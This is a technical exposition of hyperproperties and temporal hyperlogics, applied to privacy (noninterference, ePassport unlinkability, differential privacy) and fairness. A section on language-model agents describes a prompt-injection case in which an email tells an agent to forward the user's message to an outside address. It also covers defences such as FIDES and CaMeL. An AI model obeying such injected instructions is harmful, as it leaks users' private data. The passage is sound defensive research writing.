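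Once the copying program has printed 1, no sideways edge leads to a node where h is 0, so AI h holds and the observer knows the secret. After the constant program prints, such an edge always exists, so EI h and EI ¬h both hold.

Alur and colleagues also give the example of an automated game of Battleship, where each player asks about cells of the other's hidden grid. The program stores each row as a list. It answers at once if the row is empty and takes longer if it has to search the list, so an opponent who times the answers can learn about cells she never asked about. This formula forbids such leaks for any one cell:

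```
¬(¬ask EU (AI ship ∨ AI ¬ship))
```

It rules out any play in which the opponent knows whether the cell contains a ship before she has asked about it.

The sideways edges also help express a person's options. Suppose they join histories that contain the same moves by a blindfolded player. Then EF AI p holds exactly when she can choose in advance a sequence of moves that is certain to bring about p, while EF p requires only that some path leads to p. Using EF AI p is one way to answer Lamport's objection that a path can exist without a given person being able to take it.

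Observational determinism needs a further operator, which picks out nodes at the same time step that look different. The formula then requires that no such nodes ever occur.

### HyperCTL*

HyperCTL* keeps the ordinary state diagram and adds path variables to the formulas:

```
formula ::= a_s | ¬formula | formula ∨ formula
          | X formula | formula U formula | ∃s. formula
```

Each new path branches off from the most recently introduced one at the current position, and earlier paths stay available. Every temporal operator must be within the scope of a quantifier. The formula ∀s. φ is short for ¬∃s. ¬φ.

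Restricting this grammar produces the other two logics. HyperLTL is the part in which all the quantifiers come first. CTL* is the part with only one path variable (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, 2014), so each new path overwrites the last.

Finkbeiner and Rabe's example of three processes needs both features. Let p1 mean that process 1, which reads the secret, runs next. The requirement is:

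```
∀s. G (p1_s → ∀t. ∀u. G (o_t ↔ o_u))
```

Whenever process 1 is about to run, any two paths from that state must show the same output. This property holds if the scheduler fixed the order in advance and fails if it chooses the order during execution.

*The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for systems that can generate a secret. It requires that at some point a path forks into two that always look the same to the public but differ in a secret fact at the step after the fork.

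Although HyperCTL* can compare paths, it distinguishes no more systems than CTL* does. To prove this, Finkbeiner and Rabe take two bisimilar systems and evaluate the same formula on both. Whenever the formula introduces a path in one system, they copy that path in the other, choosing a state at each step that is paired with the original one. Bisimilarity guarantees that such a state exists. The paths stay matched as the temporal operators move along them, and paired states have the same labels, so every comparison gives the same result in both systems, no matter how many paths it involves.

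### A map with two dimensions

Finkbeiner and Rabe arrange the four logics in a grid:

| What the logic can distinguish | One path at a time | Several paths together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: systems with different trace sets | LTL | HyperLTL |
| Branching: systems that are not bisimilar | CTL* | HyperCTL* |

The two logics in each row distinguish the same pairs of systems, but the one on the right can express more properties. Each logic in the bottom row can also express more than the one above it.

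Finkbeiner and Rabe also explain the two dimensions in terms of information. A system gains information whenever it makes a choice. Branching-time logics can describe when this happens, and logics that compare paths can describe when the information becomes visible from outside. HyperCTL* can describe both, so it can relate the choice that creates a secret to the output that reveals it.

### What an observer knows

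Epistemic temporal logic, which is older than HyperLTL, compares traces with a knowledge operator, K. "The neighbour knows p", written K p, holds at a moment if p holds at that moment on every trace that has looked the same to her so far. Adding K to LTL gives KLTL, and adding it to CTL* gives KCTL*. In the right-hand column of the map, KLTL belongs in the upper row and KCTL* in the lower.

Clarkson and colleagues stated in 2014 that HyperLTL could express everything in KLTL, and Finkbeiner and Rabe repeated this. Bozzelli and colleagues then proved that, under the standard definitions, neither logic contains the other. Even HyperCTL* cannot express all of KLTL, and even KCTL* cannot express all of HyperLTL. The earlier result relies on a broader definition, in which traces carry extra labels that the system does not control and that formulas can use as markers.

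The diarist's lamp shows what HyperLTL lacks. Suppose the neighbour has drawn her curtains and can see only her clock. She knows at ten that the lamp is out only if it is out at ten on every possible evening. "At some point she knows the lamp is out" therefore requires a single time at which the lamp is out on all evenings. The HyperLTL formula ∀s. F ¬lamp_s is too weak, since the time may differ from one evening to the next. Comparing evenings in pairs is also too weak. Suppose there are three possible evenings, and the lamp is lit at all times not shown here:

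| | 9 o'clock | 10 o'clock | 11 o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening 1 | out | out | lit |
| Evening 2 | out | lit | out |
| Evening 3 | lit | out | out |

For any two of these evenings, there is an hour when the lamp is out on both, but there is no hour when it is out on all three. A formula that compares ten evenings at a time would have the same problem with eleven. Bozzelli and colleagues explain that HyperCTL* cannot relate an unlimited number of paths at a single moment, while KCTL* cannot follow a condition along several paths at once. The lamp requirement is still a hyperproperty, because the set of traces determines whether it holds.

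One logic contains both HyperCTL* and KCTL*. It adds operators for the past and a quantifier that can pick any path from the start, even one that has already separated from the current path. Bisimilar systems still satisfy the same formulas of this logic.

### The hierarchy of hyperlogics

HyperQPTL extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over new labels that belong to no trace. One such label, q, can mark a time:

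```
∃q. ∀s. (F q ∧ G (q → ¬lamp_s))
```

The formula requires that one can place the mark q somewhere so that, on every evening, the lamp is out at every marked time. Finkbeiner reports in his survey that HyperQPTL can express everything that KLTL can.

Coenen and colleagues compare eight logics of this kind, which researchers have built in two ways. One is to add path variables to a temporal logic. The other starts from classical logic, whose formulas refer to individual points on a trace, and adds a predicate E(x, y), which is true if x and y occur at the same time, perhaps on different traces. The requirement about the lamp then becomes:

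```
∃x. ∀y. (E(x, y) → ¬lamp(y))
```

For ordinary logics, it doesn't matter which style one chooses. LTL, for example, can express exactly the same conditions on a trace as first-order logic with an order on time, a result known as Kamp's theorem. Most of these matches fail for hyperlogics:

```
Linear:      HyperLTL  <  FO[<, E]  <  HyperQPTL   <  S1S[E]
Branching:   HyperCTL* <  MPL[E]    <  HyperQCTL*  =  MSO[E]
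```

For two logics A and B, "A < B" means that B is strictly more expressive than A. FO[<, E] is the first-order logic just described. S1S[E] and MSO[E] can also quantify over sets of points, while MPL[E] can quantify only over sets that form a complete path. HyperQCTL* is HyperCTL* with quantifiers over new labels.

Like HyperLTL, the other linear logics express only hyperproperties. The more expressive branching logics, however, can also express properties outside the branching-time class. MPL[E], for example, can express some properties that bisimilarity preserves but HyperCTL* cannot express, including those about knowledge. It can also count a state's successors, and bisimilar systems may differ in that number.

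No logic can express all hyperproperties. A logic's formulas are finite strings, so they can all be put in a numbered list, but there are too many hyperproperties for any such list. Finkbeiner thinks privacy, explainability and fairness arguably all fall under the general definition of hyperproperties, but that a single language for all of them is still out of reach.

### Can any system satisfy the formula?

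Before building a system, an engineer may want to know whether its requirements conflict. This is the satisfiability problem of determining whether any system satisfies a given formula. Algorithms can solve it for every formula of LTL and CTL*. No algorithm can do so for HyperLTL, even if the formulas have just one "for every" followed by one "for some".

Satisfiability is much easier to decide if every "for some" comes first. If a trace set satisfies a HyperLTL formula that begins ∃s. ∃t. ∀u, then the traces chosen for s and t are enough, because removing the others cannot break a "for every". An algorithm therefore has to consider only two cases, u = s and u = t. Coenen and colleagues prove that formulas with this order of quantifiers are also decidable in HyperQPTL and HyperCTL*.

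With the opposite order, a formula can require that every trace has a successor, which may force the system to have infinitely many traces. Those traces can then encode an endless computation. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025), in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL*, is Even Harder*, work out exactly how hard the problem becomes:

| Question | What has to exist for the answer to be yes | Level |
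|---|---|---|
| Does a given program ever stop? | A finite run | Σ⁰₁ |
| Does some finite trace set satisfy a HyperLTL formula? | A finite trace set | Σ⁰₁ |
| Does any trace set satisfy it? | An infinite sequence of whole numbers that meets a condition of arithmetic | Σ¹₁ |
| Does any system satisfy a HyperCTL* formula? | A suitable set of such sequences | Σ²₁ |

At the first level, a computer can search for what has to exist. It will eventually find it if it exists, but may otherwise search forever. At the second level, the thing to find is itself infinite, and no procedure is guaranteed to confirm that it exists, even when it does. A typical problem at this level is to decide whether copies of a few given tiles can cover an infinite quarter of the plane so that their edges match and one particular tile appears infinitely often along the border.

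HyperCTL* is harder still because some of its formulas hold only in larger systems. Every satisfiable HyperLTL formula holds for some countable set of traces. Fortin and colleagues construct a HyperCTL* formula that holds only in systems with a separate path for every set of whole numbers. Such a system has at least as many states as there are real numbers. They also prove that every satisfiable HyperCTL* formula holds in some system with at most that many states.

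The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It has the form of a Σ²₁ statement, so one can write a HyperCTL* formula that is satisfiable exactly if the hypothesis is true. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. If we consider only systems in which each state has finitely many successors, satisfiability is still as hard as deciding the truth of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

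None of this prevents an engineer from checking a finite system that she already has, since algorithms for that exist for both logics.

### Logics from 2025 and 2026

The quantifiers in HyperLTL range only over traces that the system can produce. Suppose a version of the secret-bit program accepts only h = 0 and always prints 0. It satisfies generalized noninterference, because the formula's quantifiers cover only secrets that occur on some trace. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) adds quantifiers over all conceivable traces. A formula can then require the system to have a trace for every possible secret input, and this program fails that requirement. Linearizability also concerns traces outside the system, because each history of the real object must match an ideal history that the object itself may never produce. When restricted to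 formulas whose trace quantifiers all come before those over time, the new logic can express exactly what HyperQPTL can.

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) combines time and knowledge with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In its main example, an applicant gets a job offer if her attributes match the recruiter's preferences. Two hiring systems make the same decisions, but only one lets her see the preferences afterwards. Suppose she has an IT background and the recruiter wanted somebody from sales. The statement "With a sales background, I would have got the offer" is then true in both systems. But she can't know this in the system that hides the preferences, because a trace in which the recruiter wanted an accountant looks the same to her.

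Evaluating such a counterfactual means comparing the actual trace with the most similar traces on which the "if" part holds. A requirement that rejected applicants know what would have got them an offer therefore involves two comparisons, one with traces that look the same to the applicant and one with the nearest alternatives to each of those. The logic stays in the linear row because its formulas translate into FO[<, E]. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* also reports that KLTL is strictly less expressive than FO[<, E] and incomparable with HyperLTL.

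HyperLTL compares traces position by position, so two runs with the same outputs can count as different just because one of them paused. Asynchronous hyperlogics relax this, for example by skipping steps at which nothing relevant changes. *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) settles the complexity of an expressive logic of this kind.

All the logics on the map ignore probabilities, so none of them can distinguish the fair coin-flipping program from the biased one. Earlier probabilistic logics, such as HyperPCTL, can compare the probabilities of events from different starting states. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) adds a logic whose qualitative part is a counterpart of HyperCTL*. Its formulas replace "on every path" and "on some path" with probabilistic versions.

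## Which class does privacy belong to?

The class privacy belongs to depends on what the observer can do and what she knows. If she can only read a system's outputs, privacy is a hyperproperty. If she can act while the system runs, or has an accomplice who can, privacy may need branching time. If she also knows how likely each output is, privacy becomes a condition on the trace distribution.

### An observer who only reads outputs

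The neighbour who watches the diarist's lamp can only read outputs, which are the public part of a trace. If she knows the diarist's habits, she can work out which secrets would fit them. She would draw the same conclusions about any two systems with the same trace set, so any definition of privacy based on those conclusions is a hyperproperty. Observational determinism, noninference and generalized noninterference are all definitions of this kind, although they differ on which programs count as private. Watching for a year only gives her more traces from the same set, though by counting them she could also learn how often each one occurs.

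### A scheduler that can react to the secret

A system can also leak a secret because one of its own parts reacts to the secret. In Finkbeiner and Rabe's example, process 1 stores a secret bit, process 2 outputs 0 and process 3 outputs 1. Each process runs once, in an order that a scheduler decides, and the observer sees the two outputs in the order they appear. No process uses the secret after process 1 stores it, so the secret can only leak through the order of the outputs.

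Suppose the scheduler fixes the order before anything runs. Six orders are possible, and each produces the same output whether the secret is 0 or 1, so the observer learns nothing about the secret.

A scheduler that picks one process at a time can follow any of eight plans. Six of them are the fixed orders again. The other two run process 1 first and then use the secret to decide what comes next. These are the four plans that begin with process 1:

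| What runs after process 1 | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3, then 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 first if the secret is 0, 3 first if it is 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 first if the secret is 0, 2 first if it is 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The last two plans reveal the secret completely. But the two systems have the same trace set, even if the labels record the secret. It contains twelve traces, one for each combination of an order and a secret. For example, the plan in the third row produces the order 1, 2, 3 with secret 0 and the order 1, 3, 2 with secret 1. The scheduler that commits in advance can also produce each of these traces, if it happens to choose that order before process 1 reads the secret.

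The systems differ only in when the scheduler settles the order, much like the early and late drinks machines. The secret can affect the output only if the scheduler settles the order after process 1 has run, so this privacy requirement needs branching time. Finkbeiner and Rabe express it with a HyperCTL* formula and with a shorter one in SecLTL, a logic that adds a "hide" operator to LTL. The operator requires a secret entering the system at the current branching to stay out of the chosen outputs until a given condition holds. Their SecLTL formula applies the operator whenever process 1 is about to run, with a condition that never holds, so the secret must stay hidden forever.

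The HyperCTL* formula covers the worst case, in which the scheduler's choices depend on the secret. Suppose instead that the scheduler waits until process 1 has run and then tosses a coin, ignoring the secret. The observer learns nothing, but the formula still fails because both output orders are possible after the secret has entered. A plain state diagram doesn't record what the scheduler bases its choice on.

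One can also examine each plan separately, as Attiya and Enea do with schedulers for shared objects. Each of the six fixed orders produces a trace set that satisfies observational determinism, but the two plans that use the secret do not. The requirement on each plan is a hyperproperty, but one needs the branching structure to know which plans the scheduler can follow.

### An observer who notices what a system refuses to do

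Focardi and Gorrieri put the secret user into the model as a separate component. Their condition, bisimulation-based non-deducibility on compositions (BNDC), compares two versions of a system. One version blocks every secret command. The other runs alongside a secret user U, who may give commands in any way at all, and the public user sees only the public events. The trace-based counterpart, NDC, makes the same comparison with a coarser relation:

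```
For every secret user U, the blocked version and the version with U must

NDC:    have the same public traces
BNDC:   be bisimilar, ignoring internal steps
```

Doors A and B can be used to build a small system that passes NDC and fails BNDC. Suppose a visitor uses a door, and a secret user's only command silently jams it. If the system blocks the command, the door behaves like door A. If the secret user can give it at any time, the door behaves like door B, which has the same traces. Other secret users may give the command only at certain moments, or never. The traces are still the same, because a command in this kind of model has no priority over the door's other steps, so the door can always open before it jams. NDC therefore holds, but BNDC fails because the two doors are not bisimilar.

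BNDC gives the right answer if the visitor can push. Suppose door A opens whenever she pushes it, unless the secret user has been active. If a push fails, she learns of that activity. NDC misses this leak because the labels record only "shut" and "open", so a failed push looks the same as no push. If the labels also recorded failed pushes, the system would fail NDC too. Clarkson and Schneider likewise need traces with richer states to express BNDC as a hyperproperty.

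However, BNDC also forbids some harmless systems. Suppose a drinks machine picks each drink by tossing a fair coin, and a secret user can make it toss the coin just before the customer pays instead of just after. This turns the late machine into the early one. The two are not bisimilar, so BNDC fails, but no customer could tell them apart by using them. Bisimilarity does not depend on who makes each choice, although the visitor decides when to push the door and the customer has no say in which drink she gets.

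### Electronic passports

The same question about who makes a choice arose over a document that billions of people carry. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standard for electronic passports, requires them to be unlinkable. This means that an outsider must not be able to tell that two uses involve the same passport. The original protocol, Basic Access Control (BAC), lets a passport and a reader check each other before they exchange personal data:

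1. The reader scans the printed data page and derives two keys from it. The keys are the same every time, and someone who can only intercept radio signals does not have them.
2. The passport's chip sends a fresh random number by radio.
3. The reader encrypts this number together with random values of its own, adds an authentication code and sends the result back.
4. The chip checks the code and the number. If both are right, it replies with an encrypted message. Otherwise it sends an error.

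French passports once sent different error messages for a wrong code and a wrong number. An attacker could record a reader's message and replay it later to any passport. Only the original passport would accept the code and then reject the number, so she could recognise it indefinitely. British passports send the same error message in both cases, and the dispute concerns this safer version.

Researchers define unlinkability by comparing the real system with an ideal one in which each passport is used only once. Nobody can link two uses of the same passport in the ideal system, because no passport is used twice. If an attacker can't tell the two systems apart, she can't link two uses in the real one either.

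In 2010, Arapinis, Chothia, Ritter and Ryan claimed that the two systems are bisimilar, but their proof depended on a bug in a verification tool. Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune (2017), in *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties*, used trace equivalence instead and proved BAC unlinkable. Filimonov, Horne, Mauw and Smith showed in 2019 that the systems are not bisimilar. Horne and Mauw (2020), in *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity*, explain the method behind this discovery and extend it to a newer protocol.

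The attacker's strategy begins with two reader sessions and one passport session. In the real system, all three can have the same keys, because two readers may have scanned the same passport. In the ideal system, the passport's keys match those of at most one reader. The passport then sends its random number, and the attacker chooses a reader and relays messages between that reader and the passport.

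| System, once the passport has sent its number | Can reader 1 succeed? | Can reader 2 succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with all keys the same | yes | yes |
| Ideal, passport matches reader 1 | yes | no |
| Ideal, passport matches reader 2 | no | yes |
| Ideal, passport matches neither | no | no |

No state of the ideal system leaves both options open. But a run in which reader 1 succeeds has a counterpart there, and so does a run in which reader 2 succeeds. Trace equivalence therefore does not distinguish the two systems, just as it does not distinguish the two drinks machines.

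The proof by Hirschi and colleagues uses two conditions that together guarantee unlinkability under trace equivalence. The messages must not reveal hidden relations between sessions, and a party's checks must succeed only if it has had an honest exchange with its proper partner. Their tool confirmed both for BAC in less than a tenth of a second. An attacker who relays messages unchanged doesn't violate the second condition, because the passport and reader have the same exchange they would have had without her.

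### What an attacker gains

The attacker needs two devices. One acts as a reader near somebody's passport, and the other as a passport near a real reader that has recently scanned one. She relays messages between them. If the chip replies without an error, she has found the passport that the reader scanned. Filimonov and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a modified reader and passport.

The attacker learns no personal data, and the attack works only while the reader still holds the passport's keys. Horne and Mauw found that off-the-shelf readers typically keep the keys until they load new ones, so she may get several attempts. They triggered the effect by accident in a lecture, when an error message showed that the passport near the reader was not the one it had scanned.

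ICAO accepted that an attacker could learn "that somebody recently passed through a passport check". It also pointed out that the latest standard includes a more secure protocol, Password Authenticated Connection Establishment (PACE). Horne and Mauw then proved that PACE fails in the same way. PACE protects the data on the chip better, but an attacker can still see whether authentication succeeded.

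They recommend that passport readers delete the keys quickly. Disguising the error message would help less, because an attacker can still tell whether authentication succeeded by seeing whether the passport and the reader go on to exchange data. A more thorough remedy is to use a new key for every session, which would make the real and ideal systems trivially bisimilar.

### Which equivalence models a real attacker?

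Researchers in this field often model privacy properties with trace equivalence. *POR for Security Protocol Equivalences* (2018) gives ballot secrecy and unlinkability as examples. Hirschi and colleagues defend the choice, arguing that bisimilarity is so restrictive that checking for it may turn up attacks nobody could carry out.

Horne and Mauw answer that their attack is real and, for PACE, easier than the one found with trace equivalence. Hirschi and colleagues had discovered a trace in which an attacker makes two honest readers authenticate each other. That attack needs both readers to be active, and adding each party's role to the messages prevents it. The attack found with bisimilarity needs only one active reader and still works after that change. Horne and Mauw add that cryptographers routinely assume an attacker who chooses her next move based on what she has seen.

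Similarity, a one-way version of bisimilarity in which the two systems never swap roles, is enough to find this attack. In the strategy above, the real system always moves first and the ideal system has to match it. Horne and Mauw still consider bisimilarity the safest choice for verification, because it covers every attack that the weaker relations detect.

The result also depends on what the labels record. The ideal system allows one successful exchange with a reader for each passport, so a success is not suspicious in itself. The attacker draws her conclusion because she knows that the reader has already scanned its passport and that the passport she is testing is somewhere else. Horne and Mauw concede that an earlier version of the strategy needs a game partly because the model doesn't show whether the reader and the passport are close together. If the labels recorded this, a success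 at a distance would produce a trace that the ideal system doesn't have, and trace equivalence would fail as well.

Another team got a different result in 2018 by changing the comparison. They used trace equivalence to compare two sessions with one passport to two sessions with different passports, and found a trace that is possible only if the passports are different. In this trace, the attacker sends the same random number to both readers and both passports reply with errors. Horne and Mauw object that such a trace can rule out a link between two sessions but can never confirm one.

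On this evidence, Horne and Mauw are right that trace equivalence, applied to the usual models, is too weak for an attacker who can choose whom to talk to. The coin-tossing drinks machine shows that the worry about false alarms is also justified in general. Privacy needs branching time when the observer or her accomplice can still make a choice after the systems begin to differ.

### Differential privacy

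All the definitions so far ignore probabilities, so they can't limit how much an observer learns from a noisy answer. Differential privacy can. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics about people. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if the following inequality holds for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of outputs:

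```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]
```

It must also hold with D and D′ swapped. No output can then be more than e^ε times as likely with one person's data as with any alternative, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

For example, suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has stolen says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a person had stolen would raise that estimate to 75 percent after hearing "yes".

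The secret-bit programs fit on the same scale if we treat h as the person's data:

| Program | Largest ratio between the two secrets | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Always prints 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prints h or not-h, each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Prints h with probability 0.9 | 9 | about 2.2 |
| Always prints h | no limit | none |

The programs in the second and third rows have the same trace set but different values of ε. Differential privacy is therefore a condition on the distribution of traces that each secret produces.

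The two ends of the ε scale correspond to earlier definitions. With ε = 0, every output must be equally likely for both secrets, which is probabilistic noninterference. At the other end, a secret-bit program has some finite ε exactly when the same outputs are possible for both secrets, which is generalized noninterference. Because any finite ε is enough, generalized noninterference accepts programs that leak almost everything.

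An observer can learn more by repeating a question. If someone answers the survey question ten times with fresh coin tosses, the ratios multiply, and ten answers of "yes" are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from someone who has stolen as from someone who hasn't. The values of ε also add when the observer chooses each question based on earlier answers. Each way of choosing questions produces its own trace distribution, and the combined limit holds for all of them.

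### Information flow in language-model agents

A language-model agent may read private data, act on text from strangers and call tools that send messages, all in a single task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward her latest message to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attack, known as a prompt injection, has succeeded. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that limits what such an attack can achieve.

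FIDES labels data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. These labels are different from the labels on states. Combined data inherits the restrictions of its parts. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. For example, a policy can allow consequential actions only if they are based on trusted data, and allow data to be sent only to people who may read it.

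Simple label tracking would also block the user's own request, because everything the agent does after reading an untrusted email would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails away from the model that plans:

1. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary. FIDES stores this in another variable.
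3. The planning model sends the contents of that variable to the manager without reading them.

The malicious email may distort the summary, but it can't change who receives it. If the plan depends on information in the emails, the planning model can request it in a restricted form, such as a yes-or-no answer. The emails can then influence the plan, but a policy may allow this risk because each yes-or-no answer limits the influence to at most one bit.

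Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injections. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without policy checks, every planner they tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1, another OpenAI model from 2024.

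FIDES does not guarantee noninterference. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker condition called explicit secrecy. Take one sequence of steps that the agent might follow, and let g be the function that describes its effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two collections of data have the same public part before these steps, they also have the same public part afterwards:

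```
if d₁ and d₂ agree on public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on public data
```

This does not compare different sequences of steps, so the agent's choice between them may still depend on a secret. The copying program shows the gap, because one can write it in two ways:

```
Version 1:   print h
Version 2:   if h = 1, print 1; otherwise print 0
```

Version 1 violates explicit secrecy because its only step copies the secret, while Version 2 satisfies it because each branch prints a constant. But both versions reveal h every time, and they have the same traces and are bisimilar. With these state labels, explicit secrecy is therefore neither a hyperproperty nor a branching-time property, since it depends on how the programmer wrote the program. If the labels also recorded the operation performed at each step, one could judge each run by itself, and explicit secrecy would be a trace property.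 That is why FIDES can enforce it by monitoring a single run.

An agent can leak a secret in the same way as version 2. Suppose it reads a confidential test result and books a follow-up appointment only if the result is positive. Even if the booking contains no text from the result, anyone who sees it can guess what the result was. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may learn a limited amount from the sequence of tool calls. They consider noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent that had read anything secret from making any tool call that might have a public effect. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

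*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems. CaMeL also separates planning from data processing and tracks where each value came from. Its extension to several agents, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels. AirGapAgent limits the private data that an agent receives for a conversation. Data that the agent never receives cannot influence its choice of tools, so withholding it also prevents the kind of leak that explicit secrecy allows.

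## Which class does fairness belong to?

People use "fairness" for several requirements, which fall into different classes under the sorting test. A shared printer is fair if every waiting job eventually prints, which one can judge from a single trace. A lender is fair if it treats similar applicants alike, or if it approves different groups at similar rates. Judging that takes several traces and usually their probabilities. Whether an applicant would have got the same decision if they had belonged to another group may depend on facts that neither the traces nor the state diagram contain.

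### Every waiting job gets its turn

In distributed computing, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, note, fairness can mean that a process that keeps trying to make progress eventually succeeds. A stronger version requires every wait to end:

```
G (waiting → F served)
```

Clarkson and Schneider call this guaranteed service and give it as an example of a trace property. The answer to the first question of the sorting test is yes, because the acceptable traces are those in which every wait ends.

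This requirement is weak, because a printer that prints a million jobs for one office between any two jobs for another still satisfies it. Scheduling theorists also measure unfairness by the largest gap between the load a process carries and the load it should carry. One can calculate this gap from a single trace, so a limit on it is also a trace property.

Suppose the printer tosses a fair coin before each job to choose between two offices that always have jobs waiting. In one trace, the coin comes up for the first office every time. That trace has probability zero, but the printer still violates the formula, which must hold on every trace. Engineers can instead require that every job prints with probability 1. This is a condition on the trace distribution, and the printer meets it.

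### Similar people, similar results

Dwork and colleagues are mainly interested in decisions about people, such as which loan offer a bank shows to whom. They require similar people to get similar results, a condition now known as individual fairness. A decision procedure M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible results. The number d(x, y), from 0 to 1, measures how much x and y differ in ways that matter for the decision. M is fair if, for all people x and y,

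```
D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)
```

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are. One choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all results.

Suppose a lender approves Carla with probability 0.80 and Dev with probability 0.65. The probabilities of approval differ by 0.15, and so do the probabilities of refusal, so D is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. If the distance between Carla and Dev is 0.10, the lender is unfair. Raising Dev's chance to 0.70 would fix this, and so would lowering Carla's to 0.75. A lender that gives everybody the same chance is always fair in this sense.

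For a lender that never uses chance, D is 0 if two applicants get the same decision and 1 if they don't. Suppose credit scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. A cut-off at 60 gives different decisions to applicants with scores of 59 and 60, so D is 1 while their distance is 0.01. Any other cut-off has the same problem, so a fair lender that doesn't use chance must give everyone the same decision. A lender that wants to favour high scores can instead approve an applicant with score s with probability s/100. The difference between two applicants' chances of approval then equals their distance.

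Individual fairness is not a trace property. A trace in which Carla gets a loan is acceptable by itself, and so is one in which Dev doesn't, but a lender without randomness must not produce both. The trace set of such a lender determines whether it is fair, so the requirement is a hyperproperty that compares pairs of traces, much like observational determinism. If the lender uses chance, both applicants may have a trace with approval and a trace with refusal, so fairness depends on the probabilities and is a condition on the trace distribution. Differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness in which x and y are databases and D compares ratios of probabilities.

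The distance d has to come from outside the model. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the hardest parts of their approach. The choice of d affects which lenders count as fair, but not which class the requirement belongs to.

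### Rates for groups

Group fairness compares how often members of different groups get a result. Its simplest form, demographic parity, limits the difference between two rates:

```
| P(hired | woman) − P(hired | man) | ≤ ε
```

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) simulates two companies. One hires both men and women with probability 0.5. The other hires men with probability 0.5 but women with probability 0.2. If each trace records one applicant's sex and result, both companies have the same four traces, because each sometimes hires and sometimes refuses both men and women. Only the first company satisfies demographic parity, which is therefore a condition on the trace distribution.

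A company can select people from different groups at equal rates and still treat individuals badly. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will seem to justify discrimination later. The selection rates are equal, but qualified members of the minority lose out to unqualified ones.

Unequal rates can also arise without unequal treatment. Suppose a university has two departments, and each treats men and women alike. One admits 80 percent of its applicants and the other 20 percent. If 90 percent of the men apply to the first department and 90 percent of the women to the second, the university admits 74 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women. Conditional statistical parity is still a condition on the trace distribution, but it avoids this problem by comparing rates only among people who share some legitimate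 factor, in this case the department.

Under individual fairness, two groups' rates can differ by at most the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move to give both groups the same distribution. In the credit example, if the second group's scores are distributed like the first group's but 20 points higher, the earthmover distance is 0.2. The lender that approves a score of s with probability s/100 approves the second group 20 percentage points more often, and no individually fair lender can produce a larger gap.

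### Mean response time

Group rates are averages over many runs, like Clarkson and Schneider's one-second limit on a service's mean response time. They point out that such a limit can apply to each run or to all runs together. In the second case, each response time can count either once or in proportion to its frequency, so there are three readings. Suppose a service handles one request per run and takes 0.1 seconds in 99 percent of runs and 20 seconds in the rest:

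| What must average at most one second | Mean | Met? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response times within each run | 0.1 s or 20 s | no | Trace property |
| The set of response times that can occur | 10.05 s | no | Hyperproperty |
| The response times of all runs, weighted by probability | 0.299 s | yes | Condition on the trace distribution |

The second reading would be useless for hiring. If we count a hire as 1 and a refusal as 0, the set of possible results is {0, 1} for both men and women at either simulated company, so its mean is 1/2 whatever the true hiring rates are.

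### Logics that compare probabilities

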